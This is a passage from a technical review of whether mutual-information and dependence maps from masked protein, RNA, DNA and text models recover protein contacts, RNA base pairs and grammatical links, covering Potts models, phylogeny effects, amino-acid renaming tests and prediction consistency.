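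Potts models avoid much of this problem because they describe the whole sequence at once:

p(x₁, …, x_L) ∝ exp[ Σ h_i(x_i) + Σ e_ij(x_i, x_j) ]

The first sum runs over positions and the second over pairs of positions. Fitting the model means finding preferences h and couplings e that reproduce how often each amino acid, and each pair of amino acids, occurs in the alignment. For the three coins, the fitted model has a coupling between the first and second coins and another between the second and third. No coupling between the first and third is necessary, because the other two already make those coins agree 82 percent of the time.

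*Identification of direct residue contacts in protein-protein interaction by message passing* (2009) turned each coupling into a score called direct information. This is the mutual information between positions i and j in a hypothetical system containing only those two positions, with their fitted coupling and the same single-position frequencies as in the alignment. For neighbouring coins, direct information equals the mutual information of 0.53 bits, but for the first and third coins it is zero, even though their mutual information is 0.32 bits.

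The original algorithm was too slow for large studies. In *Direct-coupling analysis of residue co-evolution captures native contacts across many protein families* (2011), Morcos, Pagnani and colleagues introduced an approximation that was 1,000 to 10,000 times faster. It takes the couplings from the inverse of the covariance matrix, the table of covariances between all amino acids at all positions. They tested it on 131 protein families, leaving out pairs close together along the chain, which are easy to predict. On average, 84 percent of the 20 highest-scoring pairs were contacts. For one DNA-binding domain, 19 of the top 20 pairs were contacts, compared with 13 for mutual information.

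Some high-scoring pairs that looked like errors reflected real constraints. In one bacterial protein, 17 of the top 20 pairs were contacts within the molecule, and the other three were between residues that touch when seven copies assemble into a ring. In an enzyme, the residues in one high-scoring pair were more than 14 Å apart in a single molecule, but both touch the same metal ion when two molecules join. A single molecule's structure doesn't show all such constraints, so the fraction of high-scoring pairs that are contacts within it can understate how many reflect real constraints.

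The choice of score also affects which constraints stand out. *Protein Language Models Capture Structural and Functional Epistasis in a Zero-Shot Setting* examined how the effect of one mutation depends on another. Raw scores from protein language models corresponded to contacts, but rescaling them to match laboratory measurements shifted the signal towards functional links between distant residues.

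### Dependence from shared ancestry

Alignments also contain dependence that comes from inheritance alone. Suppose a protein family splits early into two branches, and one branch acquires mutations at two unrelated positions. If neither position changes again and both branches leave equally many descendants, half of today's proteins have both old residues and half have both new ones. The mutual information between the positions is ln 2 ≈ 0.693 nats, as high as in the "New York" and "Los Angeles" example, even though no constraint links them.

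In *Impact of phylogeny on structural contact inference from protein sequence data*, Dietler, Lupo and Bitbol (2022) measured this effect in artificial families, where they knew every true link. Each sequence had 200 positions, with two possible tokens at each, and about 2 percent of the pairs of positions were linked. When they drew 2,048 sequences independently, all the methods they tested found nearly every link. They then evolved 2,048 sequences from one ancestor over 11 rounds of branching, with 15 mutations on each branch. On these related sequences, a Potts model found 28 percent more of the true links than mutual information did, or 17 percent more when both used the average product correction (APC).

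Reducing the number of mutations to five per branch made the sequences more closely related, and the highest-scoring false contacts were then between positions that had mutated early in the tree. This happened with every method, but it affected the Potts models less.

For example, suppose an early split leaves 50 positions, each correlated with the others at 0.5. Each pair then has the same mutual information as an isolated pair with that correlation. The couplings in the fast approximation are the off-diagonal entries of the inverse covariance matrix, with the sign reversed. If every position has a variance of 1, an isolated pair has a coupling of 0.67, but each pair among the 50 has a coupling of only 0.04. These couplings are small because the other 49 positions jointly predict any one position, and each contributes only a little.

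On the independent artificial sequences, mutual information with APC did about as well as the Potts models. Dietler and colleagues therefore suggest that resistance to ancestry effects may be a large part of the reason Potts models do better on real proteins. The advantage is usually attributed to their ability to separate direct from indirect dependence.

Neural networks can be even more resistant to the effects of shared ancestry. In *Protein language models trained on multiple sequence alignments learn phylogenetic relationships*, Lupo, Sgarbossa and Bitbol (2022) studied MSA Transformer, the masked model that reads a whole alignment. Its attention between sequences closely tracked how many residues the sequences differed in, so the network represents how closely they are related. They then generated artificial alignments from Potts models, with and without a family tree. Adding the tree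 reduced the accuracy of contact prediction two to three times as much for newly fitted Potts models as for MSA Transformer. Without the tree, the Potts models were more accurate, as expected, because a Potts model had generated the data.

### Contacts from a single sequence

Each protein family needs its own Potts model, fitted to many related sequences. In two families that Morcos and colleagues examined, about 250 sufficiently different sequences were enough for the top predictions. ESM-2 receives only one sequence as input, so any information it uses about coevolution must be stored in its parameters.

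Zhang and colleagues tested what ESM-2 had stored by computing the categorical Jacobian of its 3-billion-parameter version for 1,431 proteins of 200 to 600 residues, all from families with more than 1,000 known sequences. For a protein of length L, they took the L/2 highest-scoring pairs among residues more than 24 positions apart and counted how many were in contact, meaning within 10 Å. A protein of 300 residues has about 38,000 pairs that far apart in the sequence, and the test uses the top 150.

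| Method | Source of information | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model, similar to a Potts model | Alignment of the protein's family | 0.67 |
| Categorical Jacobian of ESM-2 | One sequence | 0.80 |
| Contact head added to ESM-2 | One sequence, plus training on known contacts | 0.87 |

A precision of 0.80 means that most of the strongest long-range dependences between ESM-2's predictions are at real contacts, even though ESM-2 learned only to fill in hidden amino acids and the Jacobian uses no known structures. The contact head's higher precision suggests that the network contains some contact information that the Jacobian does not capture.

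The Jacobian also resembles the linear model in its details. In an example from a ribosomal protein, the two methods' scores for individual pairs of amino acids had a rank correlation of 0.61. Across all the proteins, agreement increased with the size of ESM-2 up to about 150 million parameters, then levelled off. ESM-2 seems to have learned, for thousands of protein families, much the same statistics that biologists extract from alignments.

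### Physics, folds or pairs of motifs?

Zhang and colleagues considered three explanations for how ESM-2 predicts contacts. It might have learned the physics of folding, it might recognise a protein's family and look up the whole fold, or it might have stored shorter sequence patterns, called motifs, together with the contacts between them.

They tested the first explanation with 18 protein variants that lack part of a folded domain because of how the cell edited their genetic messages. One, a variant of myoglobin, lacks the first two helices. Their absence would expose water-repelling residues that are normally buried, so the rest of the protein is unlikely to keep its shape. But ESMFold, which predicts structures from ESM-2's internal representations, placed the remaining residues within 0.81 Å, on average, of their positions in the complete protein. Results were similar for many of the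 other variants.

A model that had learned how proteins fold should have detected the problem. However, nobody has measured the real structures of these variants, and AlphaFold2, which uses sequence alignments, made the same mistake. Earlier work provides stronger evidence against the physics explanation. It found that ESM-2 is more accurate for proteins with more relatives in its training data, even though the same physics applies to proteins with few relatives.

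Zhang and colleagues tested whether the model used folds or motifs by hiding all of a protein except two 11-residue segments that touch each other. They then revealed more of the sequence and recorded when the contact head recovered the contacts. Residues from anywhere in the protein should help about equally if the model used the whole fold, while those next to the segments should help most if it used motifs.

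Revealing neighbouring residues was about three times as effective as revealing randomly chosen ones for recovering contacts between segments close together along the chain, and about 2.5 times as effective for distant segments. The model recovered the contacts for half of the close pairs with about 16 residues revealed beside each segment. Recovering them for half of the pairs more than 100 residues apart took about 30.

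Recovery was often sudden. In a starch-binding protein, the contact between two helices was absent with 13 neighbouring residues revealed on each side and fully present with 14. Among the close pairs that recovered, 82 percent gained more than half the full score when a single residue was added. Zhang and colleagues concluded that ESM-2 has stored pairs of interacting motifs, which it identifies from the sequence around each contact.

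A rough parameter count also supports this. Storing a 20 × 20 table for every pair of positions in 20,000 families of average length 256 would take 261 billion numbers. If each position interacts with only four others, storing tables for just the interacting pairs would take about 4 billion, counting each pair once. ESM-2 improves little beyond about 3 billion parameters. The estimate shows that a network could feasibly store the important pairs, but not that it does.

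Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a long enough stretch of neighbouring residues might also have let the model recognise the whole protein. In *Mechanistic evidence that motif-gated domain recognition drives contact prediction*, Nainani, Reimer and colleagues (2025) found signs of this in two proteins where recovery was sudden. In one of them, revealing two more residues raised the recovery score from 0.02 to 0.58.

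Nainani and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a model's activations as a large number of features, few of which are active at once. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (Parsan, Yang and Yang, 2025) had shown that re-expressing ESM-2's activations this way largely preserves the accuracy of contact predictions from the Jacobian. Nainani and colleagues took features from the run that failed and put them into the run that succeeded, to see which ones the contact prediction depended on.

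In an early layer, the important features responded to short motifs. In later layers, many responded to whole domains, and these depended on the motif features. This suggests a combination of the second and third explanations, in which a few local motifs trigger the recognition of a domain. But in the first protein, the interpretable features accounted for less than half of the effect being studied in each layer, and two proteins are too few to show how ESM-2 usually works.

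### Attention heads and unfamiliar proteins

The network's attention also contains the contact information. Thorstenson's one-pass method, which averages ten attention heads chosen using known contacts, matched or beat the Jacobian on every model that reads in both directions except the smallest (8 million parameters). Combining the two methods did not improve on the heads alone, so the Jacobian does not seem to add contact information that the heads lack.

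ESM-2's training data may have included the test proteins or close relatives of them, so Thorstenson built a second test set from 553 proteins whose structures were published from September 2022 onwards, after that training data was released. Removing every protein with a close match in a large sequence database left 56, of which 39 were long enough to use. Thorstenson used ten of these to choose the heads and the other 29 for the test. The table gives results for the 650-million-parameter version of ESM-2.

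| Method | Sample of 200 proteins from Zhang and colleagues | 29 proteins without close matches |
|---|---|---|
| Best single head | 0.678 | 0.396 |
| Categorical Jacobian | 0.733 | 0.369 |
| Average of ten heads | about 0.76 | 0.459 |

The Jacobian lost 36 points and the average of ten heads lost about 30. On the unfamiliar proteins, the Jacobian did no better than a single head, although it takes thousands of passes. The ten heads also beat the Jacobian in three other models, by 5.9 to 9.4 points. But all these comparisons used the same 29 proteins, so they are not four independent confirmations.

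The drop should not all be attributed to memorisation, because removing proteins with close matches also removes many proteins from large families, where coevolution is easiest to detect. ESM-2 was trained without structures, so it cannot have memorised the contacts themselves, but it may have stored sequences and with them the statistics of their families. A Potts model would also perform worse with few relatives. The drop is therefore compatible with a model that learned coevolution but had less of it to learn for the proteins that remain.

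The second test set may also be harder because its proteins come from a different source and vary more in length. The two tests also use different atoms to measure the 8 Å contact distance, which changes which pairs count as contacts. Thorstenson treats the drop as an upper limit on how much overlap with the training sequences inflated the earlier results.

That limit covers only overlap between similar sequences. Two proteins can have the same fold with little sequence similarity, and Thorstenson did not remove proteins whose folds were already in the training data. The precision might be lower still for proteins with new folds.

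Even 0.369 is far above chance. In ubiquitin, a protein of 76 residues, only about 5 percent of the pairs at least 12 positions apart are contacts, and the share is usually smaller in longer proteins. Some of what ESM-2 has learned therefore applies to proteins without close matches, but its accuracy on well-known families is a poor guide to how much.

### Renaming the amino acids

Batra and Keluskar tested whether protein models compute contacts as a Potts model does. They replaced each amino acid with another throughout an alignment. For example, every leucine became a lysine and every lysine became a tryptophan. No two amino acids had the same replacement, so no information was lost.

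This cannot change the mutual information between two columns, which depends only on how often the combinations occur. It also leaves the contacts from a Potts model unchanged. If a and b become a′ and b′, a model with couplings

e′_ij(a′, b′) = e_ij(a, b)

and preferences renamed in the same way gives every renamed sequence the probability that the old model gave the original. The new coupling table contains the same numbers in a different order, so its Frobenius norm is the same. Batra and Keluskar prove that fitting the model to the renamed alignment gives these couplings, provided that the fitting procedure treats all amino acids alike and the symbol for a gap keeps its name.

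They then measured how many of a protein model's own top L/2 contacts survived the renaming. In one version of the test, they chose the new names at random. In the other, amino acids could swap names only within groups with similar chemistry, such as the positively charged lysine and arginine, and the five amino acids that belong to no group kept their names.

| Model | Proteins or families | Random renaming | Renaming within similar groups |
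|---|---|---|---|
| Potts model (inverse covariance) | 4 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| ESM-2, 650 million parameters | 9 | 0.015 | 0.655 |
| MSA Transformer | 4 | 0.147 | 0.536 |
| AMPLIFY, 120 million parameters | 3 | 0.056 | 0.414 |

Random renaming was just as destructive for the other sizes of ESM-2, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The supervised contact head gave nearly the same results as the Jacobian, with 0.028 for random renaming and 0.793 for renaming within groups, so the failure does not come from the Jacobian calculation.

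The choice of replacement amino acids matters more than the number of residues that renaming changes. Batra and Keluskar showed this with a control on cytochrome c, a protein of 104 residues. Renaming within groups changed 76 of them, and ESM-2 kept 0.699 of its contacts. With random amino acids at the same 76 positions, ESM-2 kept only 0.013.

This control does not show whether the renaming has to be consistent, because the random amino acids also had different chemistry. A further control could replace each residue with a random member of its own chemical group, chosen independently at each position. If ESM-2 kept most of its contacts, chemical similarity alone would explain the result.

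Another objection is that ESM-2 has never seen anything like a renamed protein, and models often fail on unfamiliar inputs. Batra and Keluskar measured unfamiliarity by how much the renaming lowered the average log-probability of the residues. More unfamiliar sequences tended to keep fewer contacts (rank correlation −0.70). But with random renaming, this measure stopped rising once six amino acids had new names, while the share of surviving contacts kept falling, from 0.354 with six to 0.015 with all twenty. Renaming within groups made the sequences steadily less probable, but ESM-2 still kept more than 0.65 of its contacts.

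The second observation is more convincing. The first could mean that the model's predictions were already about as bad as they could get, so the measure no longer reflected further unfamiliarity. Together, the two show that this measure of unfamiliarity does not fully explain the failure, but they don't rule out unfamiliarity in a broader sense as an explanation.

The sample is also small, with nine short proteins of 51 to 164 residues, and the results vary between them. Renaming within groups preserved 67.5% of the contacts in ubiquitin but only 7.1% in protein G, so similar chemistry does not always preserve the contact map.

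### Does the renaming test rule out learned coevolution?

The test rules out the claim that these models compute contacts only from the statistics of an alignment. That claim was never plausible for ESM-2, because the model receives a single sequence rather than an alignment.

A model can fail the test even if its contact predictions come entirely from coevolution. For example, a program could store a fitted Potts model for each of 20,000 families, find the family most similar to a given sequence, and return that family's couplings. After random renaming, it would no longer find the right family, so its contact map would be wrong, but it might still find the right family after renaming within similar groups. ESM-2 shows this pattern, which fits the evidence that it recognises motifs or domains.

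The result for MSA Transformer is more informative because the model received the whole renamed alignment, which still contained all the information a Potts model needs. It kept only 0.147 of its contacts, compared with roughly 0.02 expected by chance. It may therefore make some use of the statistics regardless of the amino acids' names, but most of its contact prediction evidently depends on familiar amino acids.

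A perfect model of protein physics would also fail this renaming test. The names of Sudoku digits are arbitrary, so a model that had learned the rules should give the same map after any renaming. Amino acids, however, differ physically. Leucine repels water and lysine carries a charge, so a protein with every leucine replaced by lysine would probably not fold into the same structure. On ubiquitin, ESM-2's precision fell from 0.737 to 0.053 after random renaming, while the Potts model's stayed at 0.316. But these scores used the contacts of natural ubiquitin, which a protein with the renamed sequence would probably not have.

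Batra and Keluskar conclude that accurate contacts do not prove that a model computes them through coevolution. This is right if "computes" refers to what the model does when it processes a sequence. The test does not show whether the model learned from coevolution during training. They also note that a model trained on renamed sequences might pass the test.

### The ESM-C experiment

All these studies compare maps with known contacts. Wang and colleagues also include a protein experiment in their neural-estimation paper, and they write in the abstract that the maps "recover known structural constraints" for both Sudoku and proteins. But the protein experiment measures only the quality of generated sequences.

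The protein experiments used ESM-C, a masked protein model with 300 million parameters. A small network was trained on 10,000 proteins to predict ESM-C's mutual information maps. As with Sudoku, the sampler used the predicted map to choose which positions to fill at the same time. Each method generated 500 proteins of 50 to 100 residues, which were compared with 500 natural sequences of similar length.

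They converted every sequence into a list of numbers representing its features and grouped the natural sequences into 15 clusters. They then used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, to measure how differently the natural and generated sequences were spread over these clusters.

| Method | Average passes | Divergence from natural sequences |
|---|---|---|
| One position per pass | 74.8 | 0.093 |
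| Four positions per pass | 19.1 | 0.185 |
| MI-guided, budget 2 | 15.3 | 0.136 |
| MI-guided, budget 4 | 10.0 | 0.174 |
| Eight positions per pass | 9.8 | 0.196 |

The MI-guided method came closer to the natural distribution than filling four positions per pass, and it used fewer passes. But its budget also depends on how uncertain each position is, which may explain the improvement even if the map contributed nothing. For Sudoku, Wang and colleagues included a method that used uncertainty alone. They report no such comparison for proteins, and they give one result per method with no estimate of random error.

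Even a good score would not show that the map matches contacts. The measure is not based on pairs of residues, and a model's outputs could fall into the clusters in natural proportions even if many of the sequences could not fold. At the start of generation, every position is hidden, so there is no particular protein yet whose contacts the map could match.

A direct test would be to hide part of a natural protein with a known structure, compute the map by brute force, and count how many of the map's highest-scoring pairs are contacts. With 50 hidden residues, this would take about 1,000 passes per protein, fewer than computing the Jacobian takes for a 100-residue protein.

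## What do they show about DNA, RNA and written language?

RNA allows a test much like the one that uses contacts in proteins. An RNA molecule is a chain built from four kinds of bases, A, C, G and U. It folds when distant bases pair up: A with U, G with C and, less often, G with U. Laboratory experiments can determine these pairs. DNA uses T in place of U and contains many short signals that control genes. Written language also has rules, but linguists disagree about some of the links between words.

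### Patterns in maps of DNA

Tomaz da Silva and colleagues applied their log-odds score to 14 models of DNA and RNA. Much of their work used SpeciesLM, their own masked models, which they trained on the DNA just before genes in fungi and animals. Four patterns recur in the maps:

| Pattern | Positions with high scores | Usual explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Block on the diagonal | All pairs within one short stretch | A site where a protein binds |
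| Block off the diagonal | Pairs between two short stretches | Two signals that work together |
| Antiparallel diagonal | i with j, i + 1 with j − 1, and so on | An RNA stem or an inverted copy |
| Parallel diagonal | i with j, i + 1 with j + 1, and so on | A repeated sequence |

Blocks on the diagonal often mark binding sites for transcription factors, proteins that switch genes on or off. Changing any base in such a site can stop the protein from binding, so it affects the model's predictions for all the other bases in the site. In a long run of As, by contrast, changing one A hardly affects its predictions because the rest still show the pattern. SpeciesLM predicted both kinds of sequence confidently, but only the binding sites formed dense blocks.

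To find blocks automatically, Tomaz da Silva and colleagues took the scores within every six consecutive bases and used the value that three-quarters of them exceed as the block score. They compared the block scores with laboratory data for 68 yeast transcription factors, whose binding sites cover 1.4 percent of the bases examined. The block score identified these bases about as well as a search for each protein's known binding preferences. This is a strong result because those preferences came from experiments and helped define the correct answers, whereas SpeciesLM was trained only on DNA.

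Off-diagonal blocks connect signals such as the two ends of an intron, a stretch that the cell cuts out of an RNA copy. Yeast introns usually start with GT and end with AG. In 272 of them, the starting signal depended more on the true end than on other AGs inside the same intron, so the model had not merely linked every GT to every AG. This dependence was also stronger than the dependence between random positions the same distance apart. Matching the distance matters because dependence in yeast DNA falls by about 78 percent for every tenfold increase in distance.

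In *Predicting genome-wide functional constraints with GPN-Star*, Ye, Benegas and colleagues (2026) made similar maps with a model that reads aligned genomes from many species. They found dependence among binding sites, coding regions and splice sites, and between known binding sites in a fly enhancer, a stretch of DNA that helps control a gene. The maps also helped explain why GPN-Star identified some disease variants that two standard conservation scores rated as neutral. The variants were at positions not especially conserved during evolution, but they belonged to functional elements that the maps revealed. These are individual cases, so they do not show how often a strong dependence corresponds to a real interaction.

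### Recovering the shape of RNA

When an RNA strand folds back on itself, its bases pair in reverse order. In the yeast transfer RNA (tRNA) described earlier, position 1 pairs with 72, 2 with 71, and 3 with 70. Each pair adds up to 73, which produces an antiparallel diagonal.

Tomaz da Silva and colleagues tested these patterns with RiNALMo, a masked model trained on 36 million RNA sequences without their structures. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen contact scores higher than a randomly chosen pair that is not a contact. AUROC is 0.5 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one.

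| Type of contact | Test data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary base pairs | 3,865 structures in nine RNA families | Typically above 0.9 in most families |
| Pseudoknots | 2,530 structures | 0.92 |
| Non-canonical contacts | 196 structures | 0.80 |

A pseudoknot forms when bases in the loop of one stem pair with bases outside that stem and its loop. Many prediction programs have trouble with them. Non-canonical contacts are contacts other than the standard base pairs, and many appear only in the full three-dimensional structure.

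When contacts are rare, a model with an AUROC of 0.9 can still rank many other pairs above a true contact. An RNA of 76 bases with 21 base pairs has 2,829 other possible pairs. At an AUROC of 0.9, about 280 of these would rank above a given contact on average, although a few badly missed contacts could account for much of that average. The highest scores are more reliable. Among pairs with a score above 13.5, which means a change in the odds of more than 11,000-fold, half were contacts even after excluding those that a supervised version of RiNALMo had already predicted.

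That supervised version was trained on known base pairs, and it predicted ordinary pairs better than the maps did. But it reached only 0.64 on non-canonical contacts, probably because it was trained to find ordinary pairs. The maps did not target ordinary pairs. In one tRNA, six pairs that looked like false alarms were real contacts in the three-dimensional structure.

A single map can also show several shapes that the same molecule can take. Part of an *E. coli* RNA that controls the production of tryptophan pairs with either of two neighbouring stretches, depending on how much tryptophan the cell has. The map shows both pairings, so if it were compared with only one structure, the other pairing would be wrongly counted as an error.

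All these structures were already known, so Tomaz da Silva and colleagues also looked for new ones. They searched the RNA before *E. coli* genes for regions whose maps showed at least two stems but which had no known structure. They then treated living bacteria with dimethyl sulfate, a chemical that marks As and Cs that are not in a standard base pair. Four previously unknown structures agreed with the chemical data.

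This is better evidence than another comparison with a database, because nobody knew the answers beforehand. But the chemical shows only whether a base has a partner, not which one. Alignments supported the particular pairs by showing that the paired positions had changed together during evolution. That evidence is less independent, since the model learned from evolution too. Four successes also don't give a success rate without the number of candidates that failed.

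### What the maps reveal about the models

A weak map may mean that the training data contained too little evidence of a rule. Tomaz da Silva and colleagues compared models on 266 human tRNAs. Models trained only on human DNA had learned almost nothing about tRNA structure, whatever their design or size, and even training on 3,202 human genomes did not help. Models trained on many species did much better, including some trained on no animal DNA.

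A likely reason is that a pairing rule can be detected only when both bases change together. People's genomes differ too little for this to happen often, whereas distant species have had far longer to build up these paired changes.

Other patterns come from how a model divides DNA into tokens. The Nucleotide Transformer models use tokens of six bases. Changing one base replaces the whole token, and the predictions for its six bases tend to shift together. The maps therefore contain 6 × 6 blocks along the diagonal that look like binding sites but follow the token boundaries. One way to identify these blocks would be to start the first token one base later, because they would move with the boundaries while a real binding site would stay on the same bases.

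The false patterns that the autoregressive model Evo produces at the start of genes also show up in tRNA maps, in the top-left and bottom-right corners. The real stem that joins the two ends of the molecule belongs in the other two corners.

### Dependence from copying

Parallel diagonals usually mark repeated sequences. When a sequence appears twice, a model can predict a base in one copy from the matching base in the other. This dependence is real, but it does not necessarily reflect a biological rule linking the two positions.

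Tomaz da Silva and colleagues tested this by inserting two copies of a random sequence, 2 to 20 bases long, into shuffled yeast DNA. SpeciesLM linked the matching bases, although it could not have memorised these random sequences. It did the same when the second copy was inverted, meaning reversed with every base replaced by its pairing partner.

Copying can override what a model has learned about biology. Kantroo, Wagner and Machta (2025), in *In-Context Learning can distort the relationship between sequence likelihoods and biological fitness*, gave the protein model ESM-2 two copies of the same protein segment. When one residue was hidden, the model predicted it with near certainty. Also hiding the matching residue in the other copy made the prediction uncertain again, but hiding a different residue did not. In one example, the position suited large, water-repelling amino acids such as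 tryptophan. When they changed the tryptophan in the other copy to lysine, which is charged, the model predicted lysine with high confidence.

The effect also depends on the design of the network. ESM-2 detected copies of 10 residues that were hundreds of residues apart. In CARP, a protein model that uses convolutions (filters that slide along the sequence), predictions became certain only when the repeated unit was shorter than about 70 residues. A third model's predictions never became fully certain, even with 32 copies of a short sequence. The same protein could therefore have a strong parallel diagonal in one model's map and a weak one in another's.

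Copying makes RNA stems harder to interpret because the two sides of a stem are inverted copies of each other, meaning each is the other reversed, with every base swapped for its partner. When Kantroo and colleagues added an inverted copy to random RNA sequences, the larger version of RiNALMo predicted every base with near certainty. A copy that was only reversed, or only had its bases swapped, did not help, so the model had learned the specific combination that lets RNA form a stem.

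SpeciesLM linked complementary stretches only in certain contexts, which suggests that it had learned more about RNA structure than which bases can pair. Short complementary stretches often occur by chance, so a model that only matched them could produce antiparallel diagonals even where the molecule doesn't fold.

### Looking for grammar in masked models

In dependency grammar, a sentence is a tree of links between words. Each word except one, the root, depends on another word called its head. In "Several ravens flew out of their nests", "ravens" depends on "flew". A sentence of n words has n − 1 links. Researchers can compare these links with the strongest dependences in a model's map.

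The main attempts date from 2020 and 2021 and used BERT and similar masked models, which are small by today's standards. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbed Masking*, measured the effect of one word on another as follows:

1. Hide word i and record BERT's internal representation of that position.
2. Hide word j as well and record the representation of position i again.
3. Use the distance between the two representations as the score.

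They then built the tree that best fitted the scores, using the known root of each sentence. On 1,000 English sentences, 52.1 percent of the links matched the experts' links when direction was ignored, compared with 39.9 percent when each word was linked to the next. When direction also had to match, the figures were 41.7 and 35.0 percent.

These scores come from BERT's internal activations. When Wu and colleagues used the change in the probability of the hidden word instead, the directed score fell to 34.1 percent, slightly below the baseline. BERT's activations therefore seem to contain more information about grammar than this measure of its predictions.

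Hoover, Sordoni and colleagues (2021), in *Linguistic Dependencies and Statistical Dependence*, studied the predictions more closely. For two words in a sentence, they calculated

CPMI(w_i; w_j) = log [ p(w_i | all other words) / p(w_i | all other words except w_j) ]

CPMI stands for contextualized pointwise mutual information. In the "New York" example, "York" has a probability of 1 if "New" is visible and ½ if both words are hidden, so the score is ln 2 = 0.693 nats. Averaging this score over all the words that could fill the two positions gives the conditional mutual information between those positions.

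For each of 1,700 newspaper sentences, they found the tree with the highest total score. The table shows the percentage of grammatical links that these trees contained, ignoring the links' direction.

| Source of the tree | All links | Links between words that are not neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 22 | 10 |
| Linking adjacent words | 49 | 0 |
| Word2Vec, which ignores context | 39 | 19 |
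| BERT base | 46 | 21 |
| BERT large | 47 | 13 |
| DistilBERT | 48 | 24 |
| XLNet base | 45 | 25 |

All the models did much better than chance, but none beat the baseline of linking adjacent words. Most of the links they got right were short, and BERT large was barely better than chance at finding longer ones. Among other languages, multilingual BERT beat the baseline by 2 to 4 points in French, German and Spanish, but trailed it by 9 in Korean and 7 in Turkish.

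Hoover and colleagues tested whether the meanings of words were obscuring the grammar by repeating the calculation with parts of speech, such as noun and verb, instead of words. The best result was again 48 percent. Training a model to reconstruct grammatical trees as well as predict words also made almost no difference.

### Did the models fail to learn grammar?

A model may have learned grammar even if the dependencies between its outputs match grammatical trees poorly. Wu and colleagues cite earlier tests in which BERT generally handled subject-verb agreement well. Words can also depend on each other for reasons other than grammar. "Ravens" makes "nests" more likely, but no grammatical link joins them directly in the example sentence.

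*On the Inductive Bias of Masked Language Modeling* (2021) supports this explanation with a proof that the gap between a model's estimate of conditional mutual information and the true value in the text cannot exceed the model's average prediction error, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. Training reduces that error. If it is small enough, the map shows the dependence in the language itself, and a mismatch with grammar means that statistical dependence differs from grammatical structure.

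Wu and colleagues suggest instead that BERT has learned its own "natural" syntax, which may be as useful as the one linguists designed. They tested this by giving syntax trees to a program that judges opinions in reviews. With BERT's trees, the program was right 75.99 percent of the time on laptop reviews and 81.21 percent on restaurant reviews. With a standard parser's trees, it scored 76.08 and 80.98 percent. But using only the distance between words gave 75.23 and 81.12 percent, so the trees made little difference.

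Any disagreement with linguists could count as evidence for an alternative syntax unless that syntax is tested separately. One test is whether different models find the same links. Hoover and colleagues found that their models agreed on only 25 to 48 percent of links, which makes a shared alternative syntax unlikely.

### A check on current text models

Researchers have also measured dependence in text diffusion models. *DAWN* (2026) introduces a method for filling several blanks at once. It treats two positions as linked if the attention from one to the other is high enough in the network's last few layers. The method ignores positions that receive high attention almost regardless of content, which are often punctuation marks.

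To check these links, the researchers ran LLaDA on 100 school mathematics problems and 100 programming tasks. At nine points during each answer, they chose linked and unlinked pairs of blanks. They filled one blank in each pair with the model's most likely token, ran the model again, and measured how much the prediction for the other blank changed. The typical change was much larger for linked pairs. This was also true on other datasets and for Dream.

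The experiment shows that attention helps identify positions that affect each other. But the two groups were matched only in number, and nearby words often receive more attention and also affect each other more, so distance could explain part of the difference. Because the links come from attention, the result also doesn't show whether they follow grammar.

### Why RNA gives a clearer answer

RNA contacts are physical and can be measured in a laboratory without a language model, whereas grammatical links depend partly on convention. In "It closed on Sunday", some linguists link "closed" to "Sunday", and others link "closed" to "on". Both conventions also link "It" to "closed" and "on" to "Sunday", so a perfect tree under one would match two of the three links under the other and score 67 percent. Linking adjacent words would score 67 percent under the first convention and 100 percent under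 the second.

Distance also helps to show whether a model has learned RNA structure or something simpler. About half of the grammatical links in the newspaper sentences join neighbouring words, so a model that has learned only that neighbours are related can score well. Neighbouring bases in RNA cannot pair with each other, so such a model would find no base pairs.

The rules also differ in strength. If a stem contains only the pairs A–U, U–A, C–G and G–C, all equally likely, each base determines its partner and the two share 2 bits of information, the most that two bases can. Subject–verb agreement only determines whether the verb is singular or plural, which contributes at most 1 bit. The subject and verb can easily share more information than that through their meanings.

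Differences in method may explain part of the contrast. The RNA maps came from replacing bases, while both grammar studies hid words, and hiding worked less well than replacement on yeast tRNAs. The accuracy figures are also not directly comparable, because chance accuracy is 50 percent on the RNA measure and 22 percent on the newspaper trees.

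## Do a model's predictions fit together into one distribution?

Mutual information is defined on a joint distribution, but a masked model never outputs one. The brute-force calculation has to assemble it from separate predictions, which may be inconsistent. Suppose a model gives "New" a probability of 0.5, and gives "York" 0.9 once "New" is visible. "New York" then has a probability of 0.45. If the same model gives "York" 0.5, and "New" 0.6 once "York" is visible, "New York" has a probability of 0.30. No joint distribution can give "New York" both probabilities. Statisticians call predictions compatible if they could all come from one joint distribution.

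### More predictions than one distribution needs

A joint distribution over two positions with K possible tokens each has K² probabilities. They add up to 1, so K² − 1 of them are free to vary. A model that fills one position and then the other needs K − 1 free numbers for the marginal it starts with, and K − 1 more for each token it might have written there:

(K − 1) + K(K − 1) = K² − 1

Predicting one output, and then a second given the first, provides exactly enough numbers to determine their joint distribution. A masked model also makes predictions in the opposite order, so it provides twice as many. For two Sudoku cells, it gives 160 free numbers when 80 would be enough.

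The excess grows with length. A joint distribution over L positions with |V| possible tokens has |V|^L − 1 free numbers. *Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models* shows that the predictions with only one position hidden already contain L(|V|^L − |V|^(L−1)) free numbers. For a protein of 100 residues, that is 95 times as many as needed. An autoregressive model has exactly as many as needed, so its predictions are compatible even before training.

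*Path-Dependent Denoising* (Kim, 2026) proves that if all of a masked model's predictions matched the true probabilities in the data, every order of filling in the hidden positions would give the same joint distribution. Differences between orders therefore come from imperfect learning, which can happen when the network is too small or when certain patterns of hidden positions were rare in training.

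A model's predictions can fit together into one distribution that is not the true one. In *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 models on scientific text in forward, backward and scrambled order. If the models had all learned the same distribution, they would have predicted the text equally well. The forward and backward models largely agreed, but the scrambled-order models differed strongly from both. Each model had its own joint distribution, and at most one of these could be the true one.

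### Three formulas for one quantity

Take two hidden positions, X and Y. Let r(x) be the model's probability for token x at X, p its reported marginal for Y, and q_x its prediction for Y once x is visible. Averaging these predictions gives the marginal they imply:

q(y) = Σ r(x) q_x(y)

If the predictions are compatible, q equals p. If they are not, three standard expressions for mutual information can give different results:

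a = H(p) − Σ r(x) H(q_x)

b = Σ r(x) KL(q_x ‖ p)

c = H(q) − Σ r(x) H(q_x)

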